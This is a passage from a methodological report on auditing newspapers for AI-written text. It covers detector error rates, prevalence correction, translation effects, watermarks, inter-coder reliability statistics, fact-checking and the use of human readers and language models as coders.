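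Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also tested them on 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three detected nearly everything the models wrote from a simple request. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, also checked Pangram and GPTZero before using them and found no errors.

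The largest recent test is by Desai and colleagues, whose team includes a Pangram Labs employee. The table shows Pangram's results in all four.

| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, September 2025 | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3% to 2.7%, depending on the model |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, May 2026 | 0 of 200 | None |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 0 of 495 | None of 297 from simple requests, 30 of 297 imitating an author |
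| Desai and colleagues, December 2026 | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |

These results are very good, but the tests included little ordinary local news. Russell and colleagues cite a false positive rate of 0.08% for news from the Chicago test, which had only 300 human-written news articles. One mistake in 300 is 0.33%, so the 0.08% figure is probably an average over several thresholds. Even zero false positives in 300 articles can't rule out a true rate of about 1%.

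An audit team can check a detector's false positive rate by running it on 3,000 articles that the audited newspapers published before ChatGPT, including match reports, obituaries and council stories. If the detector flags none, the rate is almost certainly below about 0.1%.

### From the share flagged to prevalence

The share flagged contains two groups: AI-written articles that the detector caught and human-written articles that it flagged by mistake.

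share flagged = (prevalence × sensitivity) + ((1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The Maryland audit flagged 9.1% of articles. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and an assumed sensitivity of 80%, the estimated prevalence is (9.1 − 0.1) / (80 − 0.1), or about 11.3%. At that prevalence, about 1,126 of every 10,000 articles would contain AI text. The detector would flag 901 of those and wrongly flag nine of the other 8,874, for a total of 910, or 9.1%.

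The false positive rate matters much more when the detector flags few articles. Pangram flagged about 0.7% of news articles at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. If the false positive rate were 1%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which is impossible. False positives alone could then account for every flag, so we could not conclude from the flags that those papers used AI.

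| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Prevalence if 9.1% flagged | Prevalence if 0.7% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 15.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 97% | 8.4% | Below zero |
| 1% | 80% | 10.3% | Below zero |
| 1% | 60% | 13.7% | Below zero |

Sensitivity is the larger source of uncertainty in the 9.1% figure, and it depends on how people use AI as well as on the software. If a detector caught 97% of articles that came straight from a model and 63% of AI-assisted articles that humans had heavily edited, its overall sensitivity would be 80% for an even mix of the two. No one has measured the actual mix in newsrooms, so an audit should publish a range of corrected figures instead of one.

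The correction also widens the estimated margin of error for the Maryland figure from 0.8 points to 1.0 point (0.8 divided by 0.799), which still doesn't account for uncertainty about the sensitivity.

Error rates differ between kinds of text, so applying a single correction to a whole collection can give misleading results. Visokay and colleagues, who estimated AI text across the web, found that an open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. They estimated false positive rates from pages published before 2022, separately by language, type of site and length, and took sensitivity from test collections. Their model estimated prevalence and the error rates together, so uncertainty about the error rates widened the range of their prevalence estimates. A news audit could do the same, with separate error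 rates by language, topic and owner.

A single flag may be wrong even when the detector's false positive rate is low. If a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 70 of 10,000 news articles at large papers, about ten of those flags are mistakes, or one in seven. Naming an outlet based on one flag is therefore risky. *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), from the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, discusses this problem in response to a dispute over a prize-winning short story.

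### How the Maryland team checked Pangram

Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.10%, and the true false positive rate probably lies between 0.04% and 0.23%. The count includes articles labeled as mixed, so it matches the audit's own definition of AI use. But the articles came from three carefully edited national papers, and the rate may be different for text such as a small weekly's club notices. The company's own figure for news is 0.001%, a hundred times lower. Choosing one rate over the other changes the corrected estimate for the 9.1% result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

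The researchers also checked whether Pangram was more likely to flag certain topics regardless of AI use. The 267 flags from 2025 varied significantly by topic, but the five early flags did not. This is consistent with real differences in AI use between topics, although five flags are too few to reveal much of a pattern.

Next, they compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and half human.

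| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The detectors agreed on 882 articles, or 88.2%. Chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.882 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.764.

The test's design makes that result look better in two ways. It left out every article that Pangram had labelled mixed, which were the hardest cases and 43% of all those it flagged. Also, half the test articles were AI-generated, compared with about one in 18 in the real collection, excluding mixed articles. At the same rates, in 10,000 articles with the real proportions, both detectors would flag 427, Pangram alone would flag 118 and GPTZero alone would flag 189. They would agree on 58% of the articles that either one flagged, compared with 77% in the balanced test. Kappa would fall to about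 0.72.

The totals would still be close, at 5.5% for Pangram and 6.2% for GPTZero, which supports using either tool to estimate the share of articles that contain AI text. But an audit that needs to identify those articles, for instance to check them for disclosure, would get a noticeably different list from each tool.

Desai and colleagues found that the newest general-purpose models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 news articles from November 2026. The models flagged 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram had classified as human-written. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so some of these may be AI-written articles that Pangram missed. At list prices, Pangram cost $376 per 1,000 documents in their tests and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27, so it is affordable to check every article with a general-purpose model too. A second version of Pangram would be a poor substitute for that check.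 Visokay and colleagues declined to count the commercial version as independent evidence because its errors were too closely correlated with those of the open version.

### The translation test

Russell and colleagues tested how machine translation affects AI detection, using English articles that Pangram had labeled as human-written, mixed or AI-generated, with 100 of each. After GPT-4.1 translated the articles into 12 languages, their AI scores were 13 points lower on average. With the labels reduced to human or AI use, 83.2% of translations kept the same label as the original, ranging from 74.7% in Vietnamese to 88.7% in Portuguese.

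| Language | Human articles newly flagged, of 100 | AI or mixed articles no longer flagged, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 32 |
| Portuguese | 7 | 27 |
| French | 9 | 35 |
| Polish | 9 | 49 |
| Vietnamese | 10 | 66 |
| Chinese | 14 | 37 |
| Japanese | 28 | 25 |

Translation hid AI text more often than it created false alarms, partly because this sample had twice as many AI and mixed articles as human ones. Most real articles are human, so the rates are more informative than the counts. If a Spanish-language paper ran every story through translation software, and 8% of the English originals contained AI text, Pangram would flag about 10% of the translations at the rates in the table. Even if the false alarm rate for Spanish were 10%, which a test of 100 articles can't quite rule out, Pangram would flag only about 16%, half the 31% it flagged in languages other than English. Translation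 by GPT-4.1 therefore can't explain the high rate.

Newer versions have not solved the problem. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that, according to the published description of Pangram 4.1, the tool is not meant to judge AI translations.

### Estimating a whole body of text at once

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated what fraction of a collection of peer reviews from AI conferences was written or substantially modified by AI, without labeling individual reviews. The same method could be applied to newspapers.

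1. The team collects articles from before ChatGPT and has a language model write articles on the same assignments.
2. It counts how often each word appears in the human articles and in the AI ones.
3. It tests the method on artificial collections whose AI share it already knows.
4. It finds the AI share that best explains the words in the new articles.

If P is the probability of a sentence in human writing, Q its probability in AI writing and α (alpha) the AI share, the probability of finding that sentence in the new collection is

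(1 − α)P + αQ

The computer tries values of α from 0 to 1 and keeps the one that makes all the observed sentences most likely.

For example, suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 1.5% of sentences in this month's news. The AI share is then (1.5 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 12.5%. This is the same calculation as the prevalence correction, with a word in place of the detector. One word would give a very unreliable estimate because its use might rise for other reasons, so the method combines many words.

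The reference texts have to match the material being audited. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used existing word frequencies from computer science abstracts, which suited the academic papers and reviews it studied but would work badly for articles about high school football. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tested how much the estimate changes when each country and academic field has its own baseline. It also ran the method on papers from 2021, when the true AI share should be close to zero. A newspaper audit could run the same check on articles from 2021, by topic and language.

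The method is preferable when no well-tested detector exists for a language, when the team can't send articles to an outside company, or when it wants a total without accusing anyone. Anyone can also inspect its word lists. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) calls it more robust than judging texts individually and reports an error below 3.5% in earlier tests. An error of that size is tolerable when the AI share is near 20%, but too large to measure a share of 0.7%.

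An estimate of AI use across a whole collection of articles is the wrong tool for a disclosure audit because it doesn't identify which articles contain AI text, and the team needs to know that before it can check them for notices. Small newspapers publish too few sentences for a stable estimate. The estimate can also rise when human reporters pick up chatbot vocabulary, and it often measures the share of sentences rather than the share of articles.

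### Where detectors are weakest

Mixed texts are a concern for the Maryland audit because they account for 3.9 of the 9.1 percentage points in its estimate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors labeled very few of these essays "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed". News may be easier to classify, since only five of 5,029 opinion pieces were flagged under either label and Pangram labeled none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages "mixed". An audit should still report the two labels separately and measure a false positive rate for each.

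Lightly edited articles are harder to deal with because the evidence conflicts on whether detectors flag light AI editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had a language model lightly refine scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Pangram flagged none of the untouched abstracts from the earlier period, so it was reacting to the editing. In a test by NeurIPS, however, Pangram flagged none of the passages that GPT-5.5 had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, and none in which AI had written 20% or less.

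NeurIPS used only ten passages, and a light edit by one model may change as much as a rewrite by another. Desai and colleagues add that Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold set by the company. That threshold need not match an audit's definition of AI use, and an audit that excludes style checks will probably still count some human articles polished with AI. Restricting the count to articles labelled wholly AI-generated doesn't fully solve this, as the Dartmouth provost's column showed. The total is most accurately described as "articles in which the detector found AI text", with a hand-checked sample to estimate how many meet the audit's stricter definition.

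Short texts cause odder failures. The essayist Freddie deBoer found that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words from one of his old essays 100% AI-written, with high confidence. It labelled the whole essay, about 5,000 words, 100% human, also with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says he used no AI and that cutting the flagged section into pieces could change its label to human. Some instability is expected, since cutting a text differently changes the windows the model classifies, but the stated confidence was clearly too high.

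Smaller windows can make Pangram miss AI text. When NeurIPS tested Pangram on ten ChatGPT-written papers, every paper scored 100% with the normal windows, but the average score fell to 62% with windows of about 50 words. In the Chicago test, Pangram did well on most passages under 50 words but missed a notable share of the short news passages written by two of the four models. An audit should score whole articles, use the same window setting throughout, and label very short items such as news briefs "cannot tell".

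Detectors vary widely in accuracy on languages other than English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human-written passages. That detector did worse than chance, giving human text higher AI scores than machine text. Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text in Visokay and colleagues' multilingual test. The commercial Pangram 4 did far better, flagging two of 20,100 control pages and catching 71% of the non-English AI text. If the older version used in Maryland also caught 71%, the 31% it flagged in other languages would correspond to a prevalence of about 44%. The gap between English and other languages would then be wider than the gap in flagged rates.

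Some writers disguise their AI text. Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through a commercial tool that disguises them. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, and Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Pangram missed a quarter of it, compared with 4% of blog posts. Disguised text makes an audit's estimate too low, so the estimate still works as a minimum.

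The last objection is that detector companies help write the studies, as Pangram's employees did with the Maryland audit and the largest test of Pangram. The company's own claims deserve some scepticism. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reported that GPTZero missed 10% of AI text and that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.2% of human text. A year later, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed at most 2.9% and Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 0.1%, though both products may have improved in between.

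Independent researchers have repeatedly found that Pangram's false positive rate is close to zero. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked it first of seven detectors, ahead of GPTZero. Auditors can test the detector themselves by including old human-written articles and known AI articles in the batches they submit, without telling the company which they are. Experienced human readers can provide a further check.

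### Watermarks and provenance records

Detectors infer AI use from style, whereas a watermark is a signal that the AI company deliberately puts into the text. In a typical scheme, a secret key splits the possible next words into two groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured words appear.

Suppose chance alone would put half the words in the favoured group, and the watermark raises that to 60%. A watermarked 400-word article would have about 240 words from the favoured group instead of 200, which is four standard deviations above average and almost impossible by chance. A watermarked 50-word brief would have about 30 instead of 25, but text without a watermark would reach 30 by chance about one time in ten.

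Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company began watermarking Claude's output worldwide in August 2026. The watermark is a secret statistical pattern in word choices. *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* (Kanchwala) reports that it survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages. This is a problem for news, because a writer has little choice of words for a score, a name or a court date.

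The second kind of evidence is a provenance record, a digitally signed note attached to a file about where the file's contents came from. Newspapers rarely publish text as files. When a reporter copies a paragraph from a document into the paper's publishing system, the record is not copied with it, so these records will help more with photographs than with articles.

Both have limited reach so far. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises watermarks from the start for models launched on or after 2 August 2026, while work on older models continues. It also promises to help outsiders detect the marks, but hasn't yet given details. The EU rules could push OpenAI and Google to do the same, according to TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'*. Until most companies add watermarks and give auditors a way to check for them, an article without one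 may still be AI-written. The marks can't help at all with articles from 2025.

A watermark also records something different from what an audit counts. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark marks text that Claude only proofread, while an outlet can publish a fully AI-written article without a label. Coders should therefore record a watermark separately from the detector's result. For disclosure, they should code it "elsewhere only", like any other machine-readable label.

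Watermarks could still improve the prevalence correction. If auditors ran published articles that carried Claude's watermark through Pangram, the share it flagged would measure its sensitivity on real news, which the laboratory tests can't do. They would first have to remove articles that Claude had only proofread, or the sensitivity estimate would be too low.

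## Agreement between human coders

A detector can score every article in an audit, but people still have to search saved pages for disclosure notices, decide hard cases such as reprinted press releases, check facts, and read samples of articles to test the detector's labels. Two careful people will sometimes disagree on any of these tasks. Unless someone measures how often they disagree, readers can't tell whether a figure reflects the newspapers or the habits of the person who coded them.

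### Reliability and training

The Venice Commission wants media monitors to produce codes that are both reliable and valid. Codes are reliable if every monitor would assign the same ones, and valid if they measure what the researchers think they measure. If an audit counted a page as disclosing AI use whenever the letters "AI" appeared on it, any two coders would agree almost perfectly, but they would also count stories about AI companies as disclosures.

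The guidelines list three kinds of reliability and a test for each.

| Kind | What it means | Test | Example in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | One coder gives an item the same code at different times | Code, wait, code again | In the last week, a coder repeats 50 pages from the first week without seeing the old codes |
| Reproducibility | Different coders give an item the same code | Two coders work separately on the same items | Two people check the same 200 pages for notices |
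| Accuracy | A coder does not depart systematically from a standard | Compare the codes with known answers | Coders check pages on which the team has planted notices |

Two coders can agree and both be wrong. If the same trainer taught them to skip the foot of the page, they will miss the same disclosure notices there and still agree. Only a test against known answers would reveal the problem. Such a test is easy to build because the team can plant notices and choose their wording and position.

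For roughly the first three days of training, the analyst in charge explains the purpose and method of the monitoring, hands out written instructions with examples, and runs practical sessions. For about the next four days, the monitors code real material under supervision while the analyst tests whether they code alike. All monitors learn every task and specialise only after the analyst trusts the results.

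The guidelines encourage monitors to consult each other about difficult items. This makes the final coding more consistent, but it would spoil a reliability test because coders who have discussed a page no longer give independent answers. Coders should therefore finish the test items alone before discussing them.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two coders agree. It can be misleading because coders would agree on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the Maryland team used to compare Pangram with GPTZero, allows for this:

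kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the coders would match if each assigned codes at random, but used each code as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

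Krippendorff's alpha pools all the coders' codes to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. It works with any number of coders and with missing codes, so it suits an audit in which six people each code part of the sample.

The usual thresholds for agreement are conventions. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch labelled kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. He took this rule from a 1969 study of television violence that he had worked on. Neither scale is based on how much coding error it would take to change a particular result.

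Two of the Maryland researchers separately assigned 100 articles to 19 topics and agreed on 87%, with a kappa of 0.85 (Russell and colleagues). Kappa is close to the raw agreement because, with so many topics, chance would produce only about 13% agreement. The language model matched people 77% of the time. The researchers give no kappa for that comparison, but with the same chance agreement it would be about 0.73, in the range where Krippendorff accepts only tentative conclusions.

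The test used 100 randomly chosen articles. "Weather" and "science and technology", the two topics with the highest AI use, each made up under 1% of the collection, so the test probably included about one article on each. It shows that the topic labels are decent on average, but it provides hardly any evidence about the two labels that matter most.

Written rules affect agreement a great deal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each coded 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, without training or discussion. Alpha exceeded 0.667 in only three studies. For a task with an alpha of 0.27, they spent a few hours rewriting the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64, though some of the gain may have come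 from reading the texts a second time.

### When almost every answer is no

Disclosures are rare, which makes agreement between coders hard to interpret, for example if two coders check the same 200 flagged articles for a notice about AI use.

| | Coder B: notice | Coder B: no notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: notice | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coder A: no notice | 4 | 188 | 192 |

The two coders agreed on 192 of the 200 articles, or 96%. But each answered "no" 96% of the time, so if they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said "no" on 92.16% of articles and "yes" on 0.16%. Chance agreement is therefore about 92.3%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.48. Alpha is also 0.48, because the coders disagreed on eight articles and chance would have produced about 15 disagreements.

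In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, coders found the category in fewer than 14% of the texts. They agreed on more than 85% of the texts in each study, but alpha was below 0.45.

Statisticians disagree about whether the low figure is a fault in kappa. Critics object that kappa treats coders as if they were always guessing, and that it gives two experts little credit for correctly recognising that most cases are negative (*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*). *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compared several alternatives and recommended the B-statistic, which stays close to the raw agreement when one answer dominates. Two others are PABAK, which doubles the observed agreement and subtracts 1, and Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently from kappa.

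These alternatives give higher agreement scores, but they would also give a high score if coder B had never opened a page and had written "no" 200 times.

| Measure | Both coders read the pages | Coder B always writes "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B-statistic | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Agreement on "notice" | 50% | 0% |
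| Agreement on "no notice" | 98% | 98% |

Only kappa, alpha and the agreement on "notice" distinguish a coder who does the work from one who does not, so the low kappa is a valid reason for caution in a disclosure audit. But kappa is unstable here, and would rise from 0.48 to 0.57 if coder A changed a single "no" to match coder B's "yes".

The simplest remedy is to report agreement for each category, as in the last two rows. Agreement on "notice" is twice the number of articles on which both coders found a notice, divided by the total number of "notice" answers, which here gives 8 out of 16, or 50%. With more than two codes, the equivalent is a separate kappa for each, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends.

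The 50% figure could have more than one cause. Each coder may be missing half the notices, or each may find every real notice but also mistakenly accept about 2% of the other pages, perhaps because a line about AI refers to a photograph. Either kind of error would produce roughly the table above.

A test set with many more disclosures can separate the two explanations. The team could collect pages from outlets known to label AI text and pages containing phrases such as "AI-assisted". In a set of 100 pages, half of them with a notice, coders who each miss half the notices would agree on about 75 pages, with a kappa of 0.33. Coders who find every notice but wrongly mark 2% of the other pages as having one would agree on about 98, with a kappa of 0.96. The set should include some pages that mention AI for other reasons, or it will be too easy to code. When estimating how many articles disclose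 AI use, the team should leave out the added pages or weight them to match their real share of articles.

For the articles in the audit itself, a third person, called an adjudicator, can decide the cases where the coders disagree. The team should keep the coders' original answers and calculate kappa from those, since agreement after a discussion is always high. Adjudication can't recover a notice that both coders missed. If all the errors in the example were missed notices, the capture–recapture formula used for content farms gives an estimate of 8 × 8 / 4 = 16 notices in total. The coders found 12 between them, so the adjudicator would never see the other four.

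Whichever way an adjudicator decides the eight split cases, between 94% and 98% of the 200 articles have no recorded notice, so the main finding holds. But the number of notices could be anywhere from four to 12, which is too wide a range for comparing how different chains word their disclosures. Russell and colleagues don't report how many people checked each of their 200 flagged articles or how often the checkers agreed. If one person checked them and missed half the notices, there would be 14 author disclosures instead of seven, and the undisclosed share would be 93% instead of 96.5%.

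### Checking the facts

The same team checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human for false claims. Of these, 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones contained at least one false claim. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be 32% to 51% for AI-labelled articles and 2% to 11% for human-labelled ones, so chance can't explain the gap. The errors included invented quotations, wrong dates and wrong statistics. One article said that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. An *Advocate-Messenger* article about the newspaper's own history said it prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

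The researchers don't state whether the fact-checkers knew each article's label, how many people checked each article, or whether two checkers would have found the same errors. Blinding matters because fact-checking has no fixed stopping point. A checker who expects mistakes in AI-written articles may look up every number in one, but accept a human-written article after looking up two or three.

Uneven effort by the checkers probably can't explain the whole difference. If 41% of the human-written articles had also contained a false claim, the checkers would have had to miss 36 of every 41. But uneven effort could easily explain part of the difference, and the same doubt applies to the claim that AI-labelled articles are 8.2 times as likely to contain errors.

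The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to AI. AI-labelled articles are more common in certain chains and on certain topics, and a paper that has no editor to check AI drafts may also lack one to check reporters' drafts. A stronger comparison would pair each AI-labelled article with a human-written one from the same outlet on the same topic. The check also left out mixed articles, so the 41% can't be applied to all AI use.

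A repeat audit could fix most of these problems cheaply. Someone outside the checking team would remove the labels and shuffle the articles. Checkers would verify the same things in each article, such as every name, date, number and quotation, and record how many they checked. A second person would recheck perhaps 50 articles, including some with no errors found. Experienced checkers may still recognise AI writing, so they should also write down who they think wrote each article. If the gap in error rates between AI and human articles is much the same when checkers guessed wrongly, their expectations did not create it.

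### People as detectors

Some people recognise AI writing very well. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who later worked on the Maryland audit, hired nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles, half of them AI-generated. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average.

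The five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the first test and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. They then read 300 articles each, in five batches, some of which contained AI text that the researchers had paraphrased or had told the model to disguise. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article.

Individual readers were much less dependable than the group. One, who relied heavily on informal language as a sign of human writing, caught at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three batches. That fell to 17% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro model, and to zero after they told the model to disguise its writing. Another reader wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last batch as AI.

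Human readers, like detectors, can wrongly flag many articles in a real audit. One of the better readers caught 97% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 6% of human ones. Among 1,000 news articles, 90 of them AI-written, this reader would flag about 88 correctly and 55 by mistake. A majority vote of the five readers removes most of these mistakes because they looked for different clues. One noticed the names that models tend to choose, another the flow of the article, and another whether quotations sounded like speech.

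The researchers paid each reader $2 per article, so five verdicts on each of 200 articles would cost $2,000. That is too expensive for a whole audit but reasonable for validation. The team would give readers a shuffled mix of flagged, mixed and unflagged articles without the scores, and the readers would mark the passages that look AI-written. Their explanations are especially useful for mixed articles, where they can help a coder decide whether a passage looks rewritten or only tidied.

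Being a good reader or writer isn't enough to qualify someone as a coder. According to a review of detection studies, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. Auditors should choose coders by testing them on articles whose origin is known. They should also repeat the test with current models, because the articles in the 2025 experiment came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which are now old.

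Ordinary readers are bad at identifying AI-written news, although the largest recent study is weak evidence. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not distinguish AI-written news fragments from human ones. But about 98% of the fragments were AI-written, so there were very few judgements of human text for comparison. The reported totals are also inconsistent. If each participant judged at least five fragments, as reported, there should be more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318. The finding that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30 is therefore only suggestive. Still, an audit can easily shuffle the order of articles and limit each session to 30.

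### Language models as coders

Auditors can use language models to look for notices, assign topics and spot AI writing. Models have quickly improved at spotting AI writing. In the 2025 experiment, the best prompted model caught 78% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 11% of human ones, far worse than the panel of readers. By November 2026 the strongest commercial models matched specialised detectors, and across 61 models accuracy correlated strongly with general ability (Desai and colleagues).

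The best evidence on ordinary coding comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who gave 13 models the same texts and codebooks as the human coders. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61. Alpha between a model and a person ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between a model and a person. The models tended to disagree with each other about the same texts that people disagreed about, which suggests that unclear texts and rules caused much of the disagreement.

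The human coders had no training, so these results don't show that a model can match a trained team. Most of the recent models agreed more with people when the rules were clearer, but two of the weakest did worse with the longer instructions. An auditor should therefore test a model on the final codebook instead of relying on its reputation.

A model that agrees well with people can still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 coding tasks from published social science and had 18 models repeat the coding. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About 31% of the conclusions based on the best models' codes differed from those based on human codes, as did half of those based on small models' codes. Most of the errors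 were failures to detect real differences.

Nakamura and colleagues would object that human codes are not the truth, so some of that 31% reflects human inconsistency. They also tested newer models. But they measured agreement on individual texts, and a comparison between groups can be wrong even when that agreement is high. Suppose a model finds nearly all the English notices but misses half the Spanish ones. Its overall agreement with people would still be high because few articles are in Spanish, yet the audit would wrongly conclude that Spanish-language papers fail to disclose their AI use more often.

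Researchers can correct for such errors with a random sample that people also code. The corrected estimate is:

corrected share = model's share in all articles + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model finds notices in 5% of 10,000 flagged articles. People code a random 400 of them and find notices in 26, or 6.5%. The model found notices in only 18 of the same 400, or 4.5%, because it missed ten and wrongly accepted two. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the model's original 5% gives a corrected share of 7%.

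If the articles are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the 400 human codes alone. Without the model, people would have to code about 820 articles to get the same precision. The estimate is more precise because it uses the human codes only to estimate the model's errors, which vary less from article to article than the notices do. This gain would disappear if the model made many errors.

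The sample that people check has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If they check only the notices that the model found, they will catch its false alarms but none of the notices it missed. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, applies the same correction to comparisons between groups. Confidence-driven inference, another of those methods, gives people more of the texts on which the model is unsure, then adjusts for the oversampling.

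Both methods cut false findings to the expected rate, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected total for the whole country can therefore be precise while a corrected comparison between two chains misses a real difference. Using 100 human codes and no model gave false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for human and model codes mixed without a correction. For a small comparison that could damage a company's reputation, an audit team should have people code all the articles.

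Models can also help find gaps in the codebook before the main coding starts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. Some articles will still be impossible to classify, and the researchers report a range for those. An audit can do the same with its "cannot tell" codes. Disagreement among the models gives a first estimate of how many texts are ambiguous, which people correct by reviewing a random sample.

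A team's choice of model and instructions can influence its result, even unintentionally. By trying different models and a few rewordings of the instructions, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses for which the human codes showed none. They recommend that researchers register these choices in advance and report every combination they tested. For an audit, that means fixing the model version, the exact instructions and the size of the human-coded sample before collection begins.

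## Measuring change over time

Suppose an audit flags 9% of newspaper articles one summer and 11% the next. Newspapers may be publishing more AI text, but the flagged share can also change because the set of newspapers is different, the news itself has changed, writers have switched to a model that the detector misses, or the audit team has updated its software. A repeated audit needs a way to rule out each of these other causes.

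### When the outlets or the news change

Between waves, newspapers close, merge, change owners and switch off their feeds. Suppose 20 of 100 papers use AI in 30% of their articles and the other 80 use it in 4%, for an average of 9.2%. If the 20 heavy users close, the average falls to 4% in the next wave, even though no surviving paper has changed its use of AI. Auditors can guard against this by comparing only the papers present in both waves and reporting arrivals and departures separately.

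The team should also record why each paper disappeared. A closure is a real change in the press, so the national figure should reflect it. A paper that has only switched off its feed is still publishing and should stay in the sample. If two titles merge, the team should record them as one new outlet and keep both old names. Ownership records should be dated too, because a chain's average AI use can jump when it buys ten papers, even if no newsroom has changed. Russell and colleagues took their ownership data from a database that was current in November 2025, two months after their collection ended.

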